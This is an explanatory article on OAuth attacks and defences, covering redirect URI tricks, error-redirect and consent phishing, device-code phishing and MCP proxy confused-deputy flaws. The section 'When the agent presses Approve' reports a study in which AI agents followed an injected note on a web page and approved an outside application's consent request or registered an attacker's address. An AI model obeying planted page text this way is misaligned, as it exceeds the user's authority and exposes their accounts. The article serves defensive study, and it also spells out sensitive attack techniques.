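Facebook was an early, large-scale example. In February 2013 the security researcher Nir Goldshlager described bypassing its redirect check with an address on Facebook's own domain that led to his site. He used the client IDs of Facebook's own applications, such as Messenger, which already had wide permissions and didn't need the user's approval.

In May 2014 the combination of a loose check of the redirect address and an open redirector became known as Covert Redirect. iTnews' *'Covert Redirect' vulnerability affects OAuth 2.0, OpenID* reported that Wang Jing, a doctoral student in mathematics at Nanyang Technological University, had blogged about it. It got a lot of press, partly because the Heartbleed bug had alarmed the industry a few weeks earlier. *Covert Redirect security vulnerability found in OAuth and OpenID* (Paganini, 2014) presented it as a flaw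 in the standards themselves.

Security companies disagreed. Symantec pointed out that an attacker only had to send requests to an unpatched server to exploit Heartbleed, whereas Covert Redirect required a vulnerable site and a user who gave permission. In *OAUTH and OpenID Covert Redirect Vulnerability* (2014), Netskope added that researchers had noted similar problems before, and suggested that providers keep a list of allowed addresses for each application, as some already did.

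The attack needs a fault at both the provider and the client, so either can prevent it. The provider is better placed to do so, because it can protect all its clients by changing one comparison, while thousands of client sites would each have to find and close every redirector. The standard is also partly to blame, because it allowed a kind of matching that is safe only if no client's site has a redirector, which a provider can't check.

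### What the 2016 proof assumed

In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016), Fett, Küsters and Schmitz built a mathematical model of browsers, servers and attackers. They set out to prove that an attacker can't reach an honest user's data or sign in as that user.

At first the proof failed because the protocol had security flaws. For example, if the server redirects the browser with HTTP status code 307 after Ana submits her sign-in form, the browser sends the form on to the client, including her password. Lodderstedt and colleagues now forbid 307 in this case and recommend 303, which makes the browser drop the form. With the flaws fixed, the researchers proved that OAuth has the properties they wanted.

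The proof holds under conditions directly relevant to Covert Redirect. The model allows a server to check only the origin of the redirect URI (its scheme, host and port), and the researchers mention Facebook as a provider with a loose default check. But the model also assumes that honest sites have no open redirectors. The protocol can therefore be secure in theory with loose checking, but this depends on a condition that real sites often break. The model also leaves out error messages, which attackers later found a way to use.

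### Why comparing addresses is hard

A server that accepts anything other than the exact registered address has to work out which parts of the address matter. Web addresses contain optional parts and alternative spellings, and two programs often interpret the same one differently. These examples all target a client whose registered address is `https://assistant.example/callback`:

| Address in the request | Why a loose check accepts it | Where the browser goes |
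|---|---|---|
| `https://assistant.example@mallory.example/` | It begins with the right site | Mallory's site, because the text before `@` is a user name |
| `https://assistant.example/callback/../go` | It begins with the registered address | `/go`, because `..` means "up one level" |
| `https://assistant.example/callback/%2e%2e/go` | It contains no visible `..` | `/go`, because `%2e` is another way to write a dot |
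| `https://assistant.example/callback?code=abc` | The check ignores what follows the `?` | The real callback, which then receives two codes |

An attacker can also encode a character twice, so that `%252e` becomes `%2e` after one decoding and a dot after the second. If the authorisation server decodes once and the client's site decodes again, the browser ends up at a different address from the one the server approved.

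The repeated `code` is a risk even though the browser goes to the right place. The server adds Ana's new code to an address that already contains Mallory's, and the client can use only one. If it uses Mallory's, Ana's remains unused. Codes normally leak too late to be useful, because the client redeems them within moments and they work only once. An unused code stays valid until it expires, so an attacker has more time to obtain it.

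### Sixteen providers in 2023

Innocenti, Golinelli and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Redirect URI Validation Falls Short, Literally*, tested how large providers handled such addresses. They started from the 15,000 most popular websites and found 728 whose sign-in page offered at least one outside provider. They excluded rarely used providers and those that blocked automated tests or demanded real personal details, which left 16 providers and 378 sites. A program signed in with test accounts while a proxy changed the path of the redirect URI on its way to the provider, using 20 variations. To test the repeated code, the researchers registered their own client.

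Six of the 16 providers accepted an altered path, and ten accepted an extra code. The researchers then tried to redeem the code with the original redirect URI, which no longer matched the one in the request, and two providers still issued a token.

| Providers | Accepted an altered path | Accepted an extra code | Issued a token despite the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, NAVER | Yes | Yes | Yes |
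| Microsoft, VK | Yes | Yes | No |
| Atlassian, Facebook | Yes | No | No |
| LINE, LinkedIn, OK, ORCID, Slack, Yahoo | No | Yes | No |
| Dropbox, Kakao, Twitter, Yandex | No | No | No |

Even with a "yes" in the first two columns, an attacker must still find a place on the client's site where the code leaks, and then get the code redeemed. The researchers showed that this was possible on a real site that used NAVER for sign-in. The site had an open redirector that had been reported in 2018 but that the owners had apparently considered too minor to fix. A link with an altered path sent the user's code to the redirector and from there to the researchers, who could then take over the account.

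In 46 of 464 sign-ins (10%), the client's callback page also leaked OAuth values to outside companies, most often advertising networks. Some networks share the page's address with every advertiser bidding to appear on it, and anyone can sign up as an advertiser.

The check at redemption stopped most of these attacks, but it can be weaker than the last column suggests. Some clients build the second redirect URI from whatever arrived at the callback, including an attacker's additions, so both copies match. When Innocenti and colleagues imitated such a client, six of the ten providers that accepted an extra code issued a token. The other four refused even though the two addresses were identical, so they must have applied a rule of their own.

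The researchers blame the standard more than the providers. RFC 6749 borrows its definition of string comparison from an older document on web addresses. That document lists the points at which a comparison stops, including where one string ends before the other, but doesn't explicitly call this last case a mismatch. Treating it as a match is a strained reading of a passage about testing for equality, and some of the providers may have chosen to be lenient. But in *FAPI2*, a discussion among people who write standards about a stricter version of OAuth for uses such as banking, a participant reports that a colleague doubted OAuth was explicit enough about exact matching.

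Microsoft had fixed its check by the time the study appeared, and NAVER did so later. The study also changed developers' tools. In *Certification*, a contributor to the OpenID sign-in standard proposed new certification tests because servers had been accepting registered addresses with extra text at the end. The software company Connect2id made its library reject any redirect URI that already contains a `code` or `state` value, as Innocenti and colleagues had recommended. They had also advised servers never to "clean up" a suspicious address, because cleaning adds a step that an attacker can exploit.

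### The rule since 2025

The working group clarified its draft guidance after hearing from the researchers, and published it as RFC 9700 in January 2025. Authorisation servers must now compare the redirect URI with the registered ones by exact string matching. The OAuth 2.1 draft contains the same rule. A server that follows this rule doesn't have to interpret the address, so it rejects the `/go` address and every address in the table of tricks.

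Exact matching is inconvenient for developers. An extra slash or a different order of parameters can break a sign-in, and Innocenti and colleagues expected providers to need a lenient setting for old clients. A client that wants to return users to a particular page has to remember it some other way, often in `state`, which can create another open redirector. Exact matching also doesn't help if the registered callback is itself an open redirector or leaks codes to advertisers, so RFC 9700 separately forbids clients and authorisation servers from operating open redirectors. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that succeeds despite exact matching when a client is connected to several services.

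A server may relax the rule for a client that proves its identity before the browser is involved. In a pushed authorisation request, the client authenticates to the server and sends its request there directly. Mallory can't edit that message, so the server may accept a redirect URI that isn't on file.

### The exception for programs on the user's own machine

RFC 9700 makes one exception to exact matching, and many AI agents depend on it. An agent that runs on Ana's laptop has no public website to receive the code. It starts a small temporary web server on the laptop and gives the loopback address, `127.0.0.1`, which on any computer means that same computer. A port number tells the laptop which program should get the connection. The agent uses whichever port is free at that moment, so its maker can't register the number in advance:

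```
Registered:  http://127.0.0.1/callback
Requested:   http://127.0.0.1:51823/callback
```

The authorisation server must accept any port here, but the rest of the address has to match. Because the code doesn't cross the network after it reaches Ana's browser, the server may also accept unencrypted `http`, which RFC 9700 forbids for other clients.

Under the exception, a matching address shows only that the code will go to some program on the machine where the browser is running, because any program there can open a port. A malicious program can therefore start a request under the agent's client ID and collect the code itself, and the consent screen is the only safeguard against this.

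The exception also forces the server to interpret the address again, since it has to know where the port begins and ends. A pattern such as `http://127.0.0.1:*/callback` looks sufficient, but it accepts this address:

```
http://127.0.0.1:80@mallory.example/callback
```

In this address, `127.0.0.1` is a user name and `80` is a password, so the browser goes to Mallory's site. A server can guard against this by using a proper address parser for loopback addresses, rejecting any that contain a user name, and accepting only digits as the port.

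### A check that its author forgot

Strict redirect rules work only if software enforces them. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for hosting and protecting websites, publishes a library for adding OAuth to MCP servers. Cloudflare's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, discloses that versions before 0.0.5 checked the redirect URI only when the client redeemed the code, not when the authorisation request arrived.

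By then the server had already sent the code to whatever address was in the request. An attacker could collect the code there and supply a registered address at the second step.

Cloudflare rated the flaw as medium, at 6.0 out of 10, partly because it considered the attack possible only where the server automatically approved clients that the user had approved before. The library let developers choose automatic approval, and many had done so. Cloudflare may have understated the risk, because a consent screen might not have stopped the attack. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that a user who sees a consent screen may not notice a wrong redirect URI, and here the screen would have shown a client that the user already knew and trusted.

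The library's author wrote in a note that he had known about the requirement and thought about it a great deal while designing the library, but forgot to put the check in the code. An automated test that sends an unregistered address and checks that the library refuses it would have caught the mistake.

### When the registered address is the trap

Exact matching doesn't help if Mallory registers his own client with his phishing site as the redirect address. He doesn't need Ana to approve anything, because OAuth also reports errors by redirecting to that address.

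Suppose Mallory sends Ana a link to the genuine sign-in server with his client ID and a scope that doesn't exist. Under RFC 6749, the server reports most errors to the client by sending the browser to the client's redirect URI. So Ana clicks a link to a company she trusts and arrives at Mallory's copy of its sign-in page. *OAuth Open Redirector* (Bradley, 2015) described this trick to the IETF in January 2015, with an invalid scope as the example.

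RFC 9700 lists two more ways to send Ana to the phishing site. In the first, Ana refuses a valid request, and the server reports her refusal to the client by redirecting her to the phishing site. In the second, the link contains `prompt=none`, which legitimate applications use to check whether a user is already signed in without showing her a page. The server must answer without involving Ana, so it redirects her at once.

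The standard requires servers to sign the user in before redirecting, except in the `prompt=none` case. It also says servers should redirect automatically only to addresses they trust, and may otherwise warn the user and let her decide. It leaves each server to decide which addresses to trust.

That is harder for agent services, which often let any software register itself. Parad (2025), in *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, raised the problem on the IETF's OAuth mailing list on 7 December 2025 while reviewing the security of MCP servers. He argued that an MCP server with open registration inevitably becomes an open redirector unless its operator approves clients in advance. Aaron Parecki, an editor of OAuth 2.1, replied that RFC 9700 already dealt with this. A server should never redirect to an address from unauthenticated registration unless the user clicks, even to report an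 error. He added that Client ID Metadata Documents would help, because they tie a client to a web domain the server can decide to trust.

Parad agreed that requiring a click greatly reduces the harm, but he doubted that many providers were thinking about it and wondered whether a change to the specification could help MCP developers avoid the problem. He had also questioned whether metadata documents would prevent the abuse. They give the server a domain to evaluate, but an attacker can buy a domain too, so the server still needs a way to tell good domains from bad ones.

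Three months later, Microsoft's *OAuth redirection abuse enables phishing and malware delivery* (2026) showed that the abuse was well established at the largest providers. It described campaigns against government and public-sector organisations. The emails posed as documents to sign, Teams meetings or password resets, and linked to the real sign-in addresses of Microsoft or Google. The links combined `prompt=none` with an invalid scope or another condition so that the request would fail. Some attackers put the target's email address in `state`, which the server returns unchanged, so that the phishing page could fill it in. Many victims arrived at sites that relay a real sign-in and steal the password and session cookie. In one campaign, the page downloaded malware instead.

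The attackers wanted a link that people and email filters would trust. They didn't need an OAuth token, and the attack didn't give them one. Microsoft disabled the applications it had found but said related activity was continuing. It advised organisations to watch for links containing `prompt=none` in suspicious emails.

That advice covers only part of the problem. Tenable's *Microsoft Entra ID 1-Click Open Redirection via OAuth Error Handling Abuse* describes three ways to cause the error through the settings of the attacker's application, so that the link itself looks normal. In one, the attacker turns off the implicit grant for his application and sends a link that requests it. Microsoft's server checks who the user is, detects the conflict and redirects her before any consent screen appears. A user who is already signed in sees no screen before the redirect, so the rule about signing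 users in first does not protect her.

Tenable, a security company, reported this in March 2026. Microsoft rated it as low severity, described it as one of a broader set of known tactics, and had not fixed it by late June. The rating makes sense if severity is measured by what the attacker gains from Microsoft's server, since he gets no access to the account at that point. But it gives little weight to how a genuine Microsoft address helps the phishing that follows. A page that shows the destination and requires a click to continue would interrupt all three of Tenable's routes, whatever caused the error, but would add a step for users of honest applications that the server doesn't yet trust.

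## Approvals given to a deceptive application, 2017 to 2026

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users received emails in which someone they knew seemed to be sharing a Google document. The link went to Google's real sign-in server and a genuine consent screen, where an application named "Google Docs" asked for full access to the user's Gmail and contacts. The application had nothing to do with Google Docs, but whoever registered it had typed in that name. This was consent phishing, the trick Mallory played on Ana with a client named after her assistant. The attack spread by itself from one account to the next.

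Zdrnja (2017), in *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs*, recorded the request while the attack was under way. Google accepted the client ID and the redirect address, which pointed to a site the attacker controlled. The request used the old implicit grant, so the access token went straight to that site. Users could have discovered the deception by clicking the application's name on the consent screen to see the developer's details, but few people would think to do that for a product they use every day.

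The application then sent the same email to everyone in the victim's contact list. A reader at a college commented under Zdrnja's post that it was exam week, when staff expected documents from students, and that some of the emails came from students' accounts.

According to Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017), the company ended the campaign within an hour. It removed the applications and fake pages, revoked the access they had gained, and promised stricter enforcement of its rules for OAuth applications. It said the attack had affected fewer than 0.1% of users, which Threatpost calculated could be as many as a million people. Google found that the attacker had used contact information but had exposed no other data. An attacker with full access to Gmail could have done much more harm by working more slowly and quietly.

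### Why a stronger sign-in doesn't help

Multi-factor sign-in requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code on a phone. A passkey is a cryptographic key that the browser uses only on the site where the user created it, so it doesn't work on a fake sign-in page. Neither stops consent phishing, because Ana signs in herself. If she is already signed in, the server may not require any proof.

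Changing her password may not end the access either, because a refresh token works until it expires or someone revokes it. In an article contributed to The Hacker News, the security company Reco says tokens from a 2026 phishing campaign survived password resets and stayed valid for weeks or months, depending on the organisation's settings. Deleting an app from her phone doesn't revoke its tokens. To end the access, Ana has to remove the client from her account's list of connected applications, or her company's administrator has to revoke the client's tokens.

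### What people remember approving

Ana can remove a client only if she knows it is there. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 Google users for *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, and 214 of them returned for a second survey. The returning participants installed a browser extension that read the list of applications connected to their accounts, so the researchers could compare the list with what participants remembered.

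Of these participants, 143 had at least one third-party app that could use their Google data, and the researchers asked them about up to three apps each. A third couldn't recall authorising at least one of these apps, and 49% hadn't known about at least one app's access to their account. In the first survey, 95 of the people who later returned had said they had never granted such access or weren't sure, but 52 of them had granted it. About four in five of those with apps rarely or never reviewed the list of apps with access.

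Participants recalled their newest app slightly less often than their oldest (74% against 81%, not a statistically significant difference), so time alone doesn't explain the forgetting. A few participants said they had given the request no thought because it came through Google. "It must be okay since it partnered with Google," one wrote. That is too few answers to show how common the belief is, but an attacker who uses a real consent screen benefits from it.

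Other studies suggest that people can understand a consent screen if someone asks them to look at it. *OAuthHub* (2026) reports a test with 100 participants, in which between 91% and 97% understood that Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability would get full access to the data in question. More than 40% were inclined to refuse. *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions* (2023) showed 200 people what four websites would request through each of their sign-in options. The companion paper *Sign in with ... Privacy* (2022) reports that 56 people changed their choice after seeing the comparison, 48 of them to a more private option.

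The participants in these experiments had been asked to think about permissions, whereas Ana sees the screen while trying to open a document. Clearer permissions would also have helped little in 2017, because the "Google Docs" screen listed the requested access accurately. Only the application's name was false, and someone who believed the name had little reason to object to the list.

### Agents that ask often

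AI agents add many more requests for approval. Most of the research on these requests concerns prompts about single actions, such as sending an email, rather than OAuth consent screens, but the same person has to read both. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that they tended either to ask the user very often or to leave decisions to an AI reviewer that the user could neither inspect nor control.

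For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured how often people approve actions they never asked for. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assistant's assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

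| Who decided | Participants | Prompts about actions beyond the task | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 238 | 96 (40%) |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 44 | 308 | 142 (46%) |
| The participant, through rules set in advance | 35 | 199 | 133 (67%) |

The 40% falls to 32% without the phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. But 12 of the 34 people in the first group let the assistant read their private messages, and 12 let it read their bank transactions. The third group isn't directly comparable, because its members saw prompts only for kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. People in all three groups reported feeling in control. No real accounts were at risk, so participants may have been more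 relaxed than they would be at home.

Offering users narrower permissions may help. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts for MCP tools that offered limits, such as allowing searches only in one folder. Participants granted lasting permissions with such limits 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited lasting ones under ordinary prompts. The study had only 16 participants, so this is weak evidence, and the limited permissions remain in force after the first use.

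### When the agent presses "Approve"

An agent that works in Ana's signed-in browser can also give the approval itself. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked agents to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. The page included a two-sentence note that said an access review was holding up the work, with instructions to choose the "default positive option". The agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, followed a link to an outside application's consent page and approved the request.

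Hossen ran a second version in which the note told the agent to register an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The unauthorised action went through in all 73 runs across both versions. When a harmless note replaced the malicious one, none of 92 runs produced a request for the unauthorised action. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise an approval, 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded.

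Hossen then moved the check to the service. Before the agent started, the service received a list of the clients and accounts named in the user's task, and it refused any approval that wasn't on the list. The agents still tried to approve in all 70 attack runs, and the service refused every time. It allowed all 73 legitimate requests. The test service had no sign-in step or further confirmation, so a real service might have stopped some of the attacks. A real authorisation server also has no information about what Ana asked her agent to do, so someone would have to build a trustworthy way to supply it.

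### Checks before the consent screen

If people can't reliably spot a deceptive client, the platform can keep its request from reaching them. One way is publisher verification, which confirms which organisation is behind an application. According to Datadog's *CoPhish* (2025), Microsoft gave organisations a setting in 2020 that stops their users from approving outside applications without a verified publisher. A platform can also review applications that request sensitive scopes. Google does this for access to Gmail, among other things, and warns users about applications it hasn't reviewed.

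Verification establishes who the publisher is, and a review covers the application as it was at the time of the review. Neither prevents a later break-in at an honest publisher. According to Reco, attackers compromised the Salesloft-Drift integration and in 2025 used OAuth tokens that customers had legitimately approved to reach the Salesforce systems of more than 700 organisations.

Companies can also require an administrator to approve certain permissions. In July 2025 Microsoft made this the default for access to all of a user's files and sites, and it announced a broader rule for late October. For applications registered inside the organisation, Datadog describes the change like this:

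| Access requested by an internal application | Default from July 2025 | Announced for late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All files and SharePoint sites | Administrator must approve | Administrator must approve |
| Email, chats and calendars | User can approve | Administrator must approve |
| OneNote notebooks | User can approve | User can approve |

An internal application can still be malicious. By default, any member of an organisation can register one, so an attacker who has taken over one employee's account can create an internal application and send it to the others. Datadog recommends turning this default off. The consent policy also doesn't apply to people with the Application Administrator role or similar ones. They can approve any access for any application that acts on their behalf, including an outside one, so attackers have good reason to target them.

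### CoPhish: a chatbot's login button

Datadog demonstrated both weaknesses with an AI agent as the lure. Copilot Studio is a Microsoft service with which customers build chatbots, and it can publish them on a demonstration page at a Microsoft address. The page looks much like Microsoft's own Copilot assistant. Against Ana, the attack would work like this:

1. Mallory builds a chatbot in his own Copilot Studio account and sets its "Login" button to open a consent request for a client that he has registered.
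2. Ana follows a link to the Microsoft page, presses "Login" and approves.
3. Microsoft's server sends the result to an address belonging to Microsoft's own chatbot service, which shows Ana a number. She types the number into the chat to finish signing in.
4. The chatbot receives her token. Mallory has added a step to its sign-in routine that forwards the token to him.

Ana sees only genuine Microsoft addresses, so even checking the redirect address carefully would reassure her. Her employer's network logs won't record the theft either, because the token goes from Microsoft's servers to Mallory without passing through Ana's computer. Datadog presented this as a demonstration, not a campaign it had observed.

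A consent policy that blocks the requested access stops the attack, however convincing the chatbot is. Datadog advises organisations to set a stricter policy than Microsoft's default and to watch their audit logs for unusual approvals and changes to a chatbot's sign-in routine. Datadog can recommend little more than caution for administrators the policy doesn't cover.

### ConsentFix: no approval to ask for

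In December 2025, Push Security (2025) reported an attack it called ConsentFix, which uses a legitimate client and shows no consent screen. The client is usually Azure CLI, a Microsoft command-line tool for managing cloud services, which Microsoft has approved in advance for every organisation. Azure CLI runs on the user's machine, so it receives its authorisation code at a loopback address.

Ana visits an ordinary website that attackers have broken into, and a page there asks her to prove she is human. Its button opens Microsoft's real sign-in page with a request in Azure CLI's name. She picks her account, and Microsoft sends her browser to the loopback address with a code. She isn't running Azure CLI, so nothing collects the code and it stays in the address bar. The original page tells her to copy the whole address and paste it there. The attacker then redeems the code on his own computer.

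The redirect check passes because the address is correct, and PKCE passes because the attacker started the request. The code leaves Ana's machine because she sends it herself. Green (2026) writes in *ConsentFix debrief* that passkeys have no effect on the attack. He links the campaign to APT29, a Russian state-affiliated group, and says it developed from an earlier campaign in which victims emailed the address back. Within days of the announcement, a security researcher had demonstrated a version where the victim only had to drag the address into the page.

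Limits on third-party consent don't cover Microsoft's own applications. An organisation can instead restrict Azure CLI and similar tools to the staff who need them, and investigate when anyone else signs in to one. But Green lists 11 Microsoft applications that are open to the attack and have known exemptions from Conditional Access, which organisations use to set conditions for signing in. The attackers also requested old scopes that the default logs don't record. Green argues for monitoring the browser, where the pasting happens. That would address the problem directly, though Push Security has a commercial interest because it sells this kind of monitoring.

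### EvilTokens and device codes

Typing a password on a television or printer is awkward, so OAuth has a separate flow for such devices. The device requests a short code from the authorisation server and displays it. The user enters the code on a phone or laptop and signs in there, while the device repeatedly checks with the server whether sign-in is complete. Once it is, the server returns the tokens in its reply to the device, so the flow has no redirect address to check.

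In device-code phishing, the "device" is Mallory's computer. He requests a code and sends it to Ana with a story about a shared document. She enters it on Microsoft's real page, completes her multi-factor sign-in, and the server gives Mallory the tokens. Even if the page shows the correct client name, Ana can't tell from it whose device is waiting.

The codes expire after 15 minutes, which used to limit the attack because many people open an email later than that. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* (2026) describes how attackers avoid this limit with a page that requests a code only when the victim clicks the link. The page may also copy the code to the victim's clipboard.

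A criminal service called EvilTokens sold this as a package from February 2026. *A real Microsoft page, a real code, and a stranger* (Heaton, 2026) gives the price as $1,500 upfront and $500 a month. The package included an AI assistant that read the stolen mailbox to work out who approved payments and where a false invoice was most likely to succeed.

In March, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Huntress had counted more than 340 targeted organisations in five countries. Reco's later article says that EvilTokens had "compromised" that many, but Huntress had counted targets. *EvilTokens Attack Hits 12,000 Microsoft 365 Inboxes* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September Microsoft had counted more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at about 10,000 organisations. *Unmasking EvilTokens* (Microsoft, 2026) announced that Microsoft and its partners had disrupted the service that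 month. Heaton reports that they seized 50 websites and that police in London arrested two men, who were later released on bail.

To defend against device-code phishing, organisations can use Conditional Access to block device-code sign-in or allow it only for approved users, devices or locations, according to Help Net Security's *EvilTokens ramps up device code phishing targeting Microsoft 365 users* (2026). A Microsoft executive told IT Brew that most organisations don't need this sign-in method. Those with meeting-room screens or similar equipment may need an exception, and administrators can check sign-in logs to see who uses it.

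Blocking the flow doesn't remove an attacker who already has access. The organisation also has to revoke the stolen refresh tokens and look for anything the attacker added. In some cases Microsoft investigated, attackers had registered a new device within ten minutes, which gave them another lasting way in. In others, they waited several hours before creating rules in the victim's inbox.

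## One approval reused for every client, 2025 to 2026

The attacks in the previous section required Ana to approve an application, paste an address or type in a code. In July and August 2025, researchers at a security company reported flaws in several MCP servers that would only have required her to follow a link. According to Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*, the servers belonged to well-known organisations, which fixed them in late September. In the simplest version of the attack, the user saw no consent screen because the authorisation server couldn't tell the attacker's client from one she had already approved.

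### Why MCP servers became proxies

The problem began with registration. The March 2025 revision of MCP, summarised in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), introduced OAuth, so clients needed an ID at every authorisation server a user might pick. The revision therefore recommended dynamic client registration (DCR), so that developers or users would not have to register each client by hand.

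Few existing authorisation servers offered DCR. Obsidian tested 660 and found it on 27 (4%), but doesn't explain how it chose the 660, so the figure is only a rough guide. Companies had good reasons to hold back. A server that lets any software register also lets in spammers, phishers and people who want to overload it. Most companies also didn't want to rebuild a working sign-in system for a protocol that was a few months old.

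A company that wanted to open its calendar to AI agents thus had an authorisation server that the agents couldn't register with. Many companies put the MCP server between the two. They registered it once, by hand, as an ordinary client of the existing authorisation server, and gave it its own registration service for agents. This made it an MCP proxy server, which acts as an authorisation server to the agents and as a single client to the company's real authorisation server, called the upstream server.

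The March 2025 rules allowed this arrangement. They gave anyone who built such a proxy five security duties, covering redirect addresses, stored credentials, session timeouts, chained tokens and error handling, but none of these duties required asking the user about each agent separately.

The proxy also has to issue its own tokens. The Model Context Protocol forbids the simpler approach, called "token passthrough", of giving each agent the calendar company's token and passing it along with every request. An agent holding that token could go straight to the calendar and avoid any limits the proxy sets, and the logs might not show which program had done what.

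### Two layers of OAuth

Suppose that the calendar company runs a proxy at `mcp.calendar.example`, and that Ana connects her assistant to it for the first time:

1. The assistant registers with the proxy and receives the client ID `c-8841`. It sends Ana's browser to the proxy with this ID and its own callback address.
2. The proxy keeps a note of which client is asking and where the answer should go. It then sends the browser to the upstream server with a new request, under its own client ID, `mcp-proxy`.
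3. The upstream server signs Ana in and asks whether she approves `mcp-proxy`. She does. The server remembers her answer and sends the proxy a code.
4. The proxy exchanges the code for a calendar token, which it keeps.
5. The proxy generates a second code and sends Ana's browser to the assistant with it. The assistant exchanges this code for a token that works only at the proxy.

From then on the assistant presents its own token to the proxy, and the proxy uses the calendar token to fetch Ana's appointments. The two authorisation requests look like this, with some parameters left out:

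```
GET /authorize?client_id=c-8841
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fcallback
Host: mcp.calendar.example

GET /authorize?client_id=mcp-proxy
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.calendar.example%2Fcallback
Host: login.calendar.example
```

The upstream server receives only the second request, which doesn't mention the assistant. The proxy would send the same request for any other client, apart from one-time values such as `state`.

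### How another client uses Ana's approval

Mallory can now get into Ana's calendar without asking her:

1. He registers a client of his own with the proxy, which gives it the ID `c-9107`. He enters `https://mallory.example/callback` as its redirect URI.
2. He sends Ana a link containing an authorisation request from this client.
3. She follows the link. The proxy finds that `c-9107` is a registered client and sends her browser to the upstream server, as `mcp-proxy`.
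4. The upstream server finds Ana's earlier approval of `mcp-proxy`, skips the consent screen and returns a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy issues its own code and sends Ana's browser to Mallory's address with it.
6. Mallory exchanges the code for a token and uses the proxy's tools on Ana's calendar.

The checks from earlier sections all pass. The upstream server compares the redirect URI with the proxy's registered address, and they match. The proxy makes the same check on Mallory's address, which passes because he registered it himself. PKCE succeeds because Mallory started the request and has the verifier.

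Mallory never holds the calendar token, so he can do only what the proxy's tools allow. But Ana would have trouble noticing him, because her calendar account lists only one connected application, the proxy, and she remembers approving it. If she removes it, she shuts out Mallory and every agent she uses through the proxy.

Computer scientists call a program in the proxy's position a confused deputy. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write some output to a file and gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

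A confused deputy is a program that holds authority for one purpose and uses it for somebody else's. Ana gave the proxy access to her calendar so that her assistant could read it. The proxy keeps no record of that purpose, so it gives the same access to any other client that requests it.

### Four conditions

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives four conditions for this attack, all of which must hold at once. An operator can therefore stop it by removing any one of them, though the remedies differ in cost:

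| Condition | What removes it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy uses one client ID upstream | A separate upstream registration for each client | Most upstream servers don't let agents register |
| Clients can register themselves with the proxy | A list of approved clients or redirect addresses | New clients have to wait for approval |
| The upstream server remembers the user's approval | A consent screen for every request | The screen names only the proxy |
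| The proxy doesn't ask for consent for each client | A consent page at the proxy | The user may see two screens |

Asking for consent upstream every time is the weakest of these. Ana would see a consent screen when she followed Mallory's link, but it would be for the proxy, which she already uses. She would have no way to learn that a different client was behind the request.

Restricting registration works better. Obsidian found that some operators accept only redirect addresses that are on the user's machine, use a known application's private scheme, such as `cursor://`, or belong to a domain approved beforehand. Mallory would then need a program on Ana's device or control of an approved domain. But the restriction also blocks unknown web-based agents, which defeats part of the purpose of MCP. The operator also has to apply it to clients that are already registered.

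MCP deprecated DCR in July 2026, but proxies that still support it remain vulnerable. Moving to Client ID Metadata Documents doesn't fix the vulnerability if the proxy accepts a document from any domain, because Mallory can publish one too.

The four conditions describe the usual attack, but a proxy can be vulnerable without meeting all of them. In one case Obsidian studied, at an unnamed company, the upstream server treated the proxy as a trusted client and never asked for consent, so an attacker didn't need an earlier approval. The attacker also didn't need to register a client, because the proxy put the client's return address inside the `state` value it sent upstream and later trusted whatever address came back. An attacker could write a link to the upstream server with his own address in `state`, send it to a user and wait for the code. The proxy's tokens also contained the user's name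 and access key, which let the attacker call the company's systems directly.

### The same flaw in website sign-in

Researchers had found the flaw in ordinary websites before MCP adopted OAuth. Many sites let visitors sign in with an account from a company such as Google or Facebook. A site's developers can connect to each company themselves or use a broker, a service that has already connected to the companies and passes the results to the site. Like an MCP proxy, a broker may register once with each company and use that registration for all its customers.

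Innocenti, who had led the 2023 study of redirect addresses, examined these brokers with different colleagues in *Only as Strong as the Weakest Link* (2024). No earlier research had looked at brokers' security, although 25% of the websites that offered this kind of sign-in used a broker. The group found vulnerabilities in more than 50 brokers, putting more than 2,000 websites at risk. Some brokers checked redirects too loosely, some exposed data that let attackers take over accounts, and some departed from recommended security practice in other ways.

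The totals cover all of these faults, so they don't show how many brokers reused a user's consent. The researchers consider the totals a lower bound. Because many sites rely on each broker, a mistake by one broker can do more damage than a mistake on a single site.

MCP is likely to add to that reliance. *OrionLink* (2026), which proposes a new design for brokered sign-in, cites MCP as a source of growing demand for brokers and warns that each broker collects sensitive sign-in data in one place. MCP also makes the attack easier to start, because open registration lets any program become a client of an MCP proxy with one request, whereas a malicious website usually has to become a customer of the broker.

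### Separate registrations or a second screen

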